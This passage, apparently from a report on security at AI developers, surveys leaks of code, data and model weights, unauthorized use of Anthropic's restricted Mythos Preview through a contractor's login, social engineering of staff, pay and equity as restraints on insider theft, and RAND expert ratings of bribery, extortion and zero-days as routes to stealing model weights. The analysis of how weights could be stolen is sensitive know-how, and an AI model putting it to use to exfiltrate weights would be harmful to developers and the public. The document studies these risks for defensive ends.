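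A few days later Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. Software companies usually scramble their code before release so that customers can run it but not easily read it, but this package included a source map, a debugging file that let anyone recover the original code, about 512,000 lines. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) reports that an intern at another company posted a link to the code early on 31 March. Anthropic promptly withdrew the package, but according to *Inside Claude Code*, people had already made more than 40,000 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub.

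The leaked code was the tool's harness, the software that connects the model to other programs and limits what it does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count harnesses among algorithmic insights, so the mistake gave competitors some of Anthropic's methods as well as ordinary code. Even if a company capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the 59.8-megabyte debugging file would leave in about eight minutes, whereas a terabyte of weights would take three months.

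Anthropic called the leak "human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no credentials or sensitive customer data. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that Roy Paz of LayerX Security thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release checks, and that Anthropic denied this. An employee who skips a check is negligent, but if staff followed the checks and the file still got out, the fault lies more with the company, which had exposed the same tool's code in a similar way in February 2025. Trend Micro found that within 24 hours criminals were using fake GitHub copies of the code to spread password-stealing malware.

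### Microsoft, xAI and DeepSeek

In 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published some image-recognition models with a link for downloading them from the company's cloud storage. By mistake, the link gave access to the whole storage account instead of one folder. It exposed 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers, passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The security company Wiz reported the problem in June 2023, and Microsoft disabled the link two days later. Microsoft said the link had exposed no customer data.

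The amount of data exposed suggests that model weights could leak the same way, because an attacker with nearly three years of access could easily download terabytes. The link also let visitors change files, so someone could have hidden malicious code in the models that other researchers were downloading.

At xAI, an employee published a key on GitHub that let anyone send prompts to at least 60 private models, some of them built for Elon Musk's other companies. A security firm warned the employee in March 2025, but the key still worked two months later. In January 2025, Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and DeepSeek secured it soon after Wiz got in touch. Neither mistake appears to have involved anyone who meant harm.

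### LLaMA and Mistral

The known leaks of weights came from people outside the developers. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence. About a week later someone posted a link to download them on the message board 4chan. The largest model had 65 billion weights at two bytes each, or about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable disk.

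The person who leaked LLaMA was presumably an approved researcher or someone close to one, but nobody has publicly identified them. Meta asked websites to remove the files, with little effect. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops. Two US senators wrote to Meta demanding an explanation. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so it evidently didn't consider losing control of such weights a disaster.

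In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The model was a compressed copy of an old one that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. Mensch didn't demand its removal but suggested, apparently as a joke, that the uploader credit Mistral.

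Neither leaker had to get past a security control, because the developers had handed over the weights themselves. Partners with trusted access count as insiders, so a customer's employee who ignores the terms without meaning harm is a negligent insider. Someone who leaks weights because they believe everyone should have them is a malicious insider, even if they expect the world to benefit, because they are knowingly misusing their access. Mensch's description suggests carelessness or enthusiasm in Mistral's case, but the motive for the LLaMA leak is unknown.

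### Access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Members of a private online chat group gained access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used the login of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

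Besides a login, the group needed the model's location. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group guessed it from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a training-data company. Knowing where Anthropic usually put its models was useful to people with a login, though such a detail may look too minor to protect.

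The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used the model for harmless tasks, not cyberattacks. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. However, Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* suggests that the breach may have exposed other Anthropic models.

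The group could use Mythos, but no report suggests that it obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut it off. A criminal looking for flaws to exploit could do serious damage with two weeks of access, and Anthropic was lucky that the people who got in were apparently just curious.

David Lindner of Contrast Security told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. If 3,000 people had access and each had a one in a thousand chance of sharing it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95% (1 − 0.999^3000). Lindner also said China must already have breached the model. That is a guess, since the group's use of a contractor's login is little evidence of what Chinese intelligence has done.

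### Staff deceived by outsiders

There is much less public evidence of outsiders tricking AI developers' staff into revealing secrets. In 2024 OpenAI said that a suspected Chinese group had posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with an error and emailed its employees an attachment containing malware. OpenAI said its security systems had blocked the emails sent to work accounts before staff saw them.

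Attackers had more success with one of OpenAI's suppliers, the analytics company Mixpanel. In November 2025 Mixpanel detected a phishing campaign by text message, and an attacker copied the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI customers. The stolen data included no prompts or model secrets. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. It is not publicly known whether the hacker deceived an employee, but an attacker who tricks a researcher into giving up a password could read similar internal discussions.

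The small number of known cases is weak evidence that such deception is rare. A company that lost a training method would have little reason to publicise the loss, whereas OpenAI could safely announce an attack that its filters had stopped. Employees may also not realise they were deceived, especially if they answered a friendly stranger's technical questions at a conference and have no suspicious email to report.

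### Why careless talk looks like normal work

Algorithmic insights may leak most easily through conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude from consulting specialists that employees who accidentally reveal information in casual conversation, conference talks or their social lives are a major risk that technical controls alone cannot address. The specialists also judged that even the weakest class of attacker, a lone amateur with several days and up to $1,000, could feasibly use some methods, including exploiting what former employees know.

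GPT-4 is a likely example of such a leak. OpenAI declined to reveal the model's size or architecture when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. That June the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that it combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each, and a newsletter published a much fuller description in July. OpenAI has never confirmed either account. If they were accurate, somebody with inside knowledge had probably shared the details.

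Rumours can also look like leaks. In October 2023 a paper by Microsoft researchers gave the size of another OpenAI model as 20 billion parameters. Because Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner, many readers assumed the researchers had accidentally revealed a secret. The researchers withdrew the paper and explained that they had taken the number from a Forbes article and had no direct knowledge of it.

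Careless disclosures are hard to spot partly because publishing is a normal part of an AI researcher's job. Researchers build their reputations on papers and talks, and employers have long attracted them by offering the freedom to publish. After a talk, someone may ask why the team chose one method over another. A good answer often includes details that aren't in the paper. The speaker has to decide within seconds whether those details are secret, and anyone watching can't tell a permitted answer from a leak.

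Companies can define more clearly what staff may share, but doing so has drawbacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include formal sensitivity labels in the third of their five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. They add publication reviews only at the fourth level, which is meant to stop most state attackers and also limits travel and remote work. A company below the fourth level may therefore leave much of the decision about what to publish to the researcher. Some companies have become stricter anyway. In 2025, Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying some papers on generative AI by six months.

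People can disagree about whether a disclosure was a leak even when they know exactly what someone shared. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. By his account, he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety, after removing anything sensitive, and asking for such feedback was normal at the company. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI has disputed parts of his wider account.

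Frequent job changes make it even harder to tell a leak from ordinary expertise. In mid-2025 Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI within a few weeks. The most useful thing such a researcher knows may be that an expensive idea doesn't work. A one-sentence suggestion that colleagues skip an experiment sounds like good judgement, but it may save the new employer months of computing time that the old one paid for.

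The former employer has little chance of proving a leak from what a competitor builds. If a competitor starts using the same technique, someone may have talked, but the competitor could also have invented it independently or worked it out from the former employer's product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and copy. A subtle training trick, by contrast, may leave no visible sign in the finished model, so the former employer might never learn that a competitor is using it.

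### How much harm these leaks have done

| Incident | What escaped | Did anyone mean harm? | How long it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2020–23 | 38 terabytes of internal data | No sign of it | Nearly three years | Microsoft disabled the link |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights offered only to researchers | Unknown | Permanent | Takedown requests, then an open successor |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights of an old model | Apparently not | Permanent | Mistral left the files online |
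| DeepSeek, 2025 | Chats, keys and logs | No sign of it | Unknown | DeepSeek closed the database |
| xAI, 2025 | Use of at least 60 private models | No sign of it | At least two months | A warning to xAI's security team |
| Anthropic's website, 2026 | Close to 3,000 unpublished files | No sign of it | Unknown | Anthropic restricted access |
| Claude Code, 2026 | About 512,000 lines of code | Not by staff | Hours officially, but copies remain | Thousands of copies, and malware |
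| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Apparently not | At least two weeks | Anthropic investigated |

Customers may have suffered more from such exposures than the developers did. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that a leak at the AI platform 302.ai exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents. A company can replace an exposed key within minutes, but it can't restore customers' privacy once a stranger has read their conversations. Leaked product plans, by contrast, lose most of their value when the product comes out, and Anthropic announced Mythos less than two weeks after its drafts became public.

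The leaked models were not the best closed models of their time. Meta was already sharing LLaMA with outside researchers, and OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks after LLaMA leaked. RAND's count of one or arguably two leaks of leading models therefore makes sense only if it includes models that developers had already shared with outsiders.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the three incidents at Anthropic show that its basic security standards are low. The incidents suggest that the company was careless with its website and software releases, and slow to notice misuse through a contractor. They are weaker evidence about how well it protects its weights, because a website system and a public software package are meant to deliver files to the public, while servers that hold weights are not. Other developers may have made similar mistakes that no journalist or security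 researcher found.

This difference probably explains why mistakes have exposed so much code but, as far as anyone knows, no leading closed model's weights. Staff handle code and documents all day and regularly send them outside the company, but few ever need to move a weights file. Microsoft's open link, which nobody at the company noticed for almost three years, shows that a mistake large enough to expose weights is possible. But the documented leaks of weights began when a developer gave copies to people outside the company. A developer that lets customers use a model only on servers it controls may still lose control of who uses it, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but those customers have no copy of the weights to pass on.

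## Pay and equity as temptation and restraint

Pay may affect whether an employee decides to steal a file, but it has little effect on whether they accidentally leave one open to the internet. Leading AI developers pay many of their staff millions of dollars, mostly in shares that employees receive over several years and can lose by leaving. These shares give staff a strong reason not to risk dismissal, but they also make some people rich enough not to fear it.

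### Salaries, shares and recruitment offers

OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, when it had about 4,000 staff, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Employees also receive salaries, which start above $200,000 for many jobs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the average award at about 34 times what large technology companies typically gave before going public.

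Anthropic recorded $1.07 billion in stock-based pay for the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). That averages about $200,000 for each of its 5,300 employees, or $800,000 at an annual rate. Accountants normally value an award on the day the company grants it, so the figure leaves out any later rise in the share price.

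Employees come to own these shares in stages, as they vest. Walker explains in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that start-ups usually spread vesting over four years, with nothing vesting in the first year. On that schedule, someone with a $4 million award would leave with nothing after 11 months and with $2 million after two years.

Competition for staff has shortened the wait before new employees' first shares vest. OpenAI cut it from 12 months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, and xAI made a similar change, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reports that OpenAI wanted new staff to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares. New employees therefore also have less to lose if they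 are dismissed in their first months, when the company knows them least.

A few researchers have received far larger offers. Wilkins reports in *Well Stocked* that technology companies offered some AI experts hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and occasionally more than a billion. The New York Times reported that Meta hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that OpenAI responded to Meta's recruiting with one-time bonuses for some of its top researchers and engineers, in some cases worth millions of dollars. Offers like Deitke's are a poor guide to what an ordinary researcher could earn elsewhere, but they show researchers how much a rival might pay for someone with the right knowledge.

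### From shares to cash

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged sales for their staff. In late 2024, about 400 current and former OpenAI employees were eligible to sell up to $10 million of stock each, according to Goldman's *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (2024). A year later OpenAI raised the limit to $30 million. More than 600 people sold $6.6 billion in total, and about 75 of them reached the limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. The others averaged at most about $8.3 million each. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back another $7 billion of shares.

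Many employees chose to keep their shares. OpenAI authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion in October 2025, but staff sold only about two-thirds of that, according to Gilbert (2025). 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff also sold less than investors wanted to buy in early 2026, perhaps because they expected a better price after a stock-market listing.

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that its staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion other awards. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) values their holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million per employee.

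Most employees hold much less than the $44 million average. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 of the 5,300 staff hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million, although CNBC put the second group at a minimum of 400. If the figure of about 2,800 is right, the median employee holds more than $10 million, and early hires account for much of the gap between the median and the average. SpaceX's listing in June similarly left roughly 400 current and former staff with stakes above $100 million, according to Fortune (2026).

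Much of the wealth at Anthropic may still be unvested. The company had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026), so more than four-fifths of its staff had worked there for less than two years when it listed. If their shares vest evenly over four years, these newer employees owned less than half of their original awards at that point. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company published its 2026 earnings.

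### Contractors and data workers

People who label data, rate answers or handle customer support for AI developers often work for other companies and normally receive no shares in the developer. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers employed by the outsourcing company Sama took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. In 2025 The Guardian reported that people who rated answers from Google's Gemini through the contractor GlobalLogic earned at least $16 an hour. At $16 an hour, a full-time rater makes about $32,000 a year and would need 47 years to earn OpenAI's average stock award for 2025. Doctors, lawyers and programmers who write training material as contractors can earn several times as much as these raters.

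Low-paid contractors usually have less access than researchers, but their access can still be valuable, as the Mythos Preview breach showed. For example, a rater may see answers from an unreleased model.

### The case that equity prevents theft

Unvested shares work like a deposit that an employee loses for misconduct. Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a similar arrangement in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). Police and other enforcers would earn a generous pension and lose it if caught taking bribes. An AI researcher with $10 million in unvested shares would be foolish to risk them by selling a login for $25,000, the amount hackers said they had offered a CrowdStrike employee.

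Wealth also makes a bribe less useful. A $100,000 bribe would double the savings of someone who has $100,000 but add only 1% to a fortune of $10 million. Some OpenAI employees who sold the full $30 million in shares put their remaining shares into charitable funds, according to The Currency, so they presumably had little need for more money.

Shares can keep employees loyal even after vesting, as long as they still own them. If an employee with $30 million of stock steals something and the share price falls 5% as a result, the employee loses $1.5 million even if nobody discovers who did it. This is a weak restraint on small thefts, which would hardly move the price.

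### The case that it doesn't

Unvested shares do the least to restrain an employee who is about to leave, because that person will lose them anyway and a new employer may replace them. Yet much of the known copying of AI secrets allegedly happened as employees were leaving. Vesting can also delay a departure without changing the employee's loyalties, as Alfozan's reported remark about waiting for his stock suggests.

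An employee who has sold their vested shares loses only future pay if dismissed. Xuechen Li allegedly sold xAI stock before copying the company's files. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, paying its staff more than $9 billion. These sales help keep employees who would otherwise leave out of frustration, but they also reduce how much of an employee's wealth depends on the company.

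Large rewards for some people may anger others. An engineer on $600,000 may feel badly paid if a colleague doing similar work has become rich. At Anthropic, about 200 employees with less than $1 million in shares work alongside hundreds who have more than $100 million, often because they joined at different times. Pay gaps are also growing across the wider industry. Walker found that pay for AI engineers at start-ups rose more than 30% in a year, while the average package for a new start-up employee in 2025 was half what it had been in 2022.

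Money is also a poor restraint on people who act from conviction. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, after four months there and two months before any of his shares would vest. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth by refusing. OpenAI later said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. Both men acted lawfully, but the loss of shares would not deter someone equally willing to give them up who believed that the public should have a model's weights.

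Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Staff who care more about the company's mission than its share price should be harder to bribe. They may also be more likely to act against the company if they decide it has abandoned the mission.

A public listing creates another temptation. An employee who knows that an important model has failed its tests can profit by trading the company's shares before the news comes out, without finding a rival or foreign government to buy the secret.

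### A simple model of the decision

The economic theory of crime, which Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treats an offender as someone who compares gains with expected losses. Applied to an insider, theft pays when

B > p(E + L) + C

Here B is the gain from the theft, and p is the chance of being caught. E is the value of the shares the insider would forfeit. L is the legal and career loss, including the value the insider places on staying out of prison. C is the personal burden, such as guilt, effort and the strain of secrecy, which the insider bears whether or not anyone finds out.

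The table applies the model to three imaginary people. The numbers are illustrative, and each person has the same chance of being caught so that the effect of pay is easier to see.

| | Researcher with unvested shares | Researcher whose shares have vested | Low-paid contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being caught (p) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Shares forfeited (E) | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| Legal and career loss (L) | $5 million | $5 million | $100,000 |
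| Personal cost (C) | $500,000 | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Gain above which theft pays | $5 million | $2 million | $35,000 |

The first researcher's threshold is 0.3 × ($10 million + $5 million) + $500,000 = $5 million. Vesting lowers it by $3 million. The contractor's threshold is less than 1% of the first researcher's but still above the $3,000 to $15,000 that criminals typically offer insiders. If the contractor thinks the chance of being caught is only 5%, the threshold falls to $10,000, within that range.

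The gain B includes only what the theft adds. Suppose a rival would pay the first researcher $20 million to join without any files and $21 million with them. The gain from stealing is $1 million, which is too little to make theft worthwhile for either researcher. Large recruitment offers therefore give most researchers a better reason to change jobs than to steal.

The result is different if the researcher takes no files but explains a secret technique at the new job, which the old employer would find very hard to prove. Suppose the chance of being caught is 1% and explaining the technique feels like ordinary work, so C is close to zero. The researcher has already given up the unvested shares by leaving, so the threshold is 0.01 × $5 million = $50,000. A slightly better bonus could be worth more than that. Equity therefore protects files much better than it protects algorithmic insights that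 people remember.

A government that wanted the weights could offer far more than either researcher's threshold, such as the $25 million share that follows from Banerjee's tentative price. In the model, the first researcher would accept that offer even if certain to be caught, since the expected loss would be $15.5 million. This is unrealistic because the model assumes that a thief who is caught keeps the money. If the authorities would seize the money, theft is worthwhile only when (1 − p)B is greater than p(E + L) + C. With a 30% chance of being caught, the first researcher's threshold rises to about $7.1 million, and if detection is certain, no payment is large enough.

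The model has other gaps. It assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a contractor and a millionaire, and that insiders know their chances of being caught, which they may badly underestimate. Motives such as loyalty to another country fit only if someone assigns them a dollar value. An angry employee might enjoy harming the company, which would make C negative. If revenge were worth $2 million to the second researcher, C would be minus $2 million, and that person would steal without being paid. Coerced insiders stand to lose something by refusing as well as by stealing, and careless or deceived employees never make the calculation.

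### Tests on ordinary employees

A field experiment at an American call centre partly supports the model. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) studied employees whose pay rose with the number of successful fundraising calls they reported. The company secretly varied how many doubtful reports it checked. Some employees cheated more when checks became rarer, as the model predicts, but many others didn't change their behaviour. Employees' views of how fairly the company treated them partly explained the difference.

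Other research suggests that people compare their pay with what they think they should get. In *Can Wages Buy Honesty?*, Chen and Sandino (2012) found that convenience stores paying more than similar stores nearby had less employee theft. They controlled for many differences between stores, but the better-paying ones may also have attracted more honest applicants or had better managers. Jerald Greenberg's *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990) is closer to an experiment, comparing two factories that temporarily cut pay by 15% with a third that didn't. Theft rose at both factories that cut pay, but much more at the one where managers barely explained the cut. It fell when normal pay returned.

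The evidence on financial distress is mixed. *Theft by Employees* (Hollinger and Clark, 1983) surveyed thousands of American workers and found that job dissatisfaction explained theft better than money troubles did. But *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct* (Dimmock, Gerken and Van Alfen, 2021) found that financial advisers were more likely to break professional rules after their own homes lost value. The study compares the same adviser at different times, so it largely avoids the problem that people in debt may differ from others in many ways. A sudden loss may matter more than having little money to begin with.

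### How far this applies to millionaires

Most of this research is about people who earned ordinary wages and stole goods or small sums. Financial need is unlikely to explain much theft by researchers with $10 million. The findings on fairness probably apply better, because well-paid people also compare themselves with their colleagues. But nobody has tested whether an engineer with $2 million in shares resents a colleague with $100 million enough to steal. A smaller reward for joining late may also seem fairer than an unexplained pay cut.

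Financial advisers are the closest comparison, since many are well paid and have legitimate access to valuable things. Wealthy AI staff could suffer similar losses. Some may borrow against their shares, or owe tax on shares they can't yet sell. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that many Anthropic employees plan to buy family homes and support relatives. If the share price then fell by 80%, someone who had borrowed heavily would be in financial trouble, and in the model their unvested shares would restrain them only a fifth as much.

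Some well-known insiders were already rich. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, earned about $120 million in bonuses there. He left in January 2016 to start a company that Uber bought within months. Google's sister company Waymo accused him of downloading about 14,000 files before he left, and in 2020 he pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. Levandowski had far more money than most AI researchers do, and his new company could make him even richer.

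Rajat Gupta, a former head of the consulting firm McKinsey, was also worth many millions when he passed secrets from the board of Goldman Sachs to the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam in 2008. A jury convicted him in 2012. He had not traded on the information himself, and his reward seems to have been mainly a valuable friendship and the prospect of future business.

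## Expert estimates of insiders and outside attackers as routes to model weights

Nobody has publicly documented an employee stealing the weights of a leading closed model, so there are no past cases for estimating how likely such a theft is. The available estimates are expert judgements, and the best-known ones come from the RAND study cited earlier, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It lists 38 ways of getting at a model's weights and estimates how well each would work for five classes of attacker. RAND's later study of algorithmic insights uses the same classes.

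### Five classes of attacker

The researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent security specialists from industry, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers. Only two specialised in insider threats.

The researchers listed a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully on a real system. When there was no public evidence, they relied on several experts vouching for it. The list runs from password guessing to a military takeover of a data centre.

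Nevo and colleagues rank attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. Each class has roughly the resources shown here.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker working alone | One skilled person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million |
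| OC4 | State-backed group or foreign intelligence agency | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

The researchers put insiders in OC3 alongside crime syndicates because stopping either takes about the same investment, although the defences only partly overlap. A disgruntled employee doesn't have the ten people and million dollars typical of an OC3 operation, and may have little hacking skill, but already has the access that a syndicate would have to gain from outside the company.

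This grouping is convenient for a company planning its security budget, but it makes insiders and outsiders hard to compare. The study gives each method one score for all of OC3, describing the class member who is best at that method, so an employee who acts alone has no separate score.

### Scores for people and for software

The scores run from 1, for methods unlikely to work, to 5. The table shows three methods from the study's category of human intelligence, which means getting information or access through people. Social engineering, or tricking staff into helping the attacker, belongs to a different category. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

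| Method | Type of insider involved | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | Recruited employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | Coerced insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | Placed agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Social engineering | Unwitting insider | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

None of the 38 methods scores higher than social engineering for any class of attacker. This makes sense because a deceived employee, unlike one who is offered a bribe, doesn't know that anything is wrong and so has no reason to refuse or report the approach.

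The estimate for bribery rises from 1 for a lone professional to 4 for a crime syndicate. The gap is a little surprising, since criminals typically offer insiders $3,000 to $15,000 for access, and a lone professional with $10,000 could afford some of those bribes. The experts may have thought that a lone professional would struggle to find the right employee, or to reach the weights with a purchased login.

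Placing an agent is the only method in the table that the experts considered impractical for criminals. It scores 3 for an ordinary state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. This fits the public record, in which states have placed agents but seem to prefer recruiting people who already have access.

The scores can't rank methods for the most powerful attackers, because 20 of the 38 methods score 5 in the last column. Those 20 include every human intelligence method, so a leading state that badly wanted a model's weights could choose between people and software based on cost, speed or secrecy.

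### What a score of 4 means

Each point on the scale covers 20 percentage points, so a score of 1 means a chance of up to 20% that one operation using that method succeeds, and a score of 4 means a 60 to 80% chance. Four conditions make these percentages less alarming than they look.

"Success" means the method directly helps the attacker get to the weights, even if other steps must follow. If a theft needed three separate steps, each with a 70% chance of success, it would work about 34% of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

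The scores are for a hypothetical average technology company with only basic, widely available security. A developer that requires two people to approve access to its weights should do better, but the study gives no scores for well-defended companies.

The percentages also apply to a whole operation rather than to each employee approached. A gang may contact many employees before one agrees, so a score of 4 for bribery doesn't mean that 60 to 80% of employees would take the money. The score is consistent with the Tesla and BBC employees' refusals of large offers.

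Finally, the scores estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed, but not how often anyone tries. A company needs both to estimate its yearly risk. Extortion and bribery have identical scores, but coercion was the sole or main motive of only five of the 209 American spies in Herbig's study. Both findings can be right if extortion often works but intelligence services seldom use it.

The numbers are also less precise than they look in a table. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The researchers showed them draft scores and encouraged them to challenge any they thought wrong, which may have pulled opinions towards the drafts. The published figures are rough averages, which the researchers call a "center of mass" of opinion. Views varied little on ordinary hacking but widely on human intelligence, so a 4 for bribery could be the average of much lower and higher estimates.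 The experts agreed more about weaker attackers than about states. They did generally agree that insiders are a significant source of risk.

### Repeated attempts

Even the lowest score can mean a serious risk if attackers keep trying. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the top of the range for a score of 1, then at least one of five independent attempts succeeds with a probability of about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

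That calculation assumes the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. But attempts against the same company face the same defences. Suppose a quarter of companies have a weakness that lets each attempt succeed 80% of the time, and the rest stop every attempt. The average chance per attempt is still 20%, but the chance that at least one of five attempts against a randomly chosen company succeeds is only about 25%.

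Attempts can also affect one another. If an employee reports a bribe, the company may warn everyone else, which makes the next approach less likely to succeed. Attackers may also learn how the network is built from a failed intrusion, which improves their chances the next time. The 67% figure therefore illustrates how risks accumulate but is a poor forecast for any particular developer.

### How the estimates differ for insights

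In their 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five classes of attacker and extended the list of methods to 44. By their count, 38 came from the earlier study and six were new. Ten of their 20 experts attended a workshop in San Francisco and the other ten contributed remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually.

The experts in this study rated human intelligence as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, whereas in 2024 every human intelligence method scored 1 for the two weakest classes. Much of the difference comes from the asset being targeted, since a person can reveal a technique in conversation but not a file of weights.

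The new list also includes more human intelligence methods. Besides former employees and elicitation, it lists seduction separately, because the community of leading AI researchers is small and meets often at conferences. Three of the six new methods involve watching or listening to people at work. The recorder that prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan hid at OpenAI would fit this category.

The two sets of ratings aren't directly comparable. In 2026, each expert answered yes or no to whether a method was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high rating therefore mostly reflects how many experts thought a method feasible, rather than an 80% chance that it works. The 2026 findings about people are described in words, without a table of scores like the one in the earlier study.

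The second study is also not fully independent confirmation of the first, because it comes from the same organisation, two researchers worked on both, and participants started from the earlier framework. Three of the 20 experts specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research. A panel with more AI researchers might have had different views about how freely colleagues talk, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

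### The case for insiders

The simplest argument that insiders are the likelier route to the weights is that they already have working logins and know the systems, while outsiders have to get past a company's defences. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden flaws in AI models, makes this argument. It also cites an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. ByteDance said that press accounts had exaggerated the damage. Sabotage is different from theft, but the case suggests that even junior staff can get close to a valuable model.

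Insiders with physical access also don't have to send huge files over a monitored network. That advantage may be shrinking. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that compressing the weights can help a remote attacker steal them.

Better protection against hackers also makes insiders a larger share of the total risk. RAND's researchers warned that insiders are one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at the second of their five security levels, which stops most professional attackers working alone. A company that spent its whole security budget on keeping outsiders out could remain exposed to insiders without realizing it.

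Many insiders can't access the weights, which weakens the argument that insiders have a head start over outside attackers. Linwei Ding had legitimate access to thousands of pages about Google's data centres, but the documents he took contained no models. If only a few dozen people can copy the weights, and each needs a colleague's approval, an insider's head start is much smaller than it looks. Those few people would also be the first suspects after a theft, while a hacker abroad may never face arrest.

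### The case for remote attack

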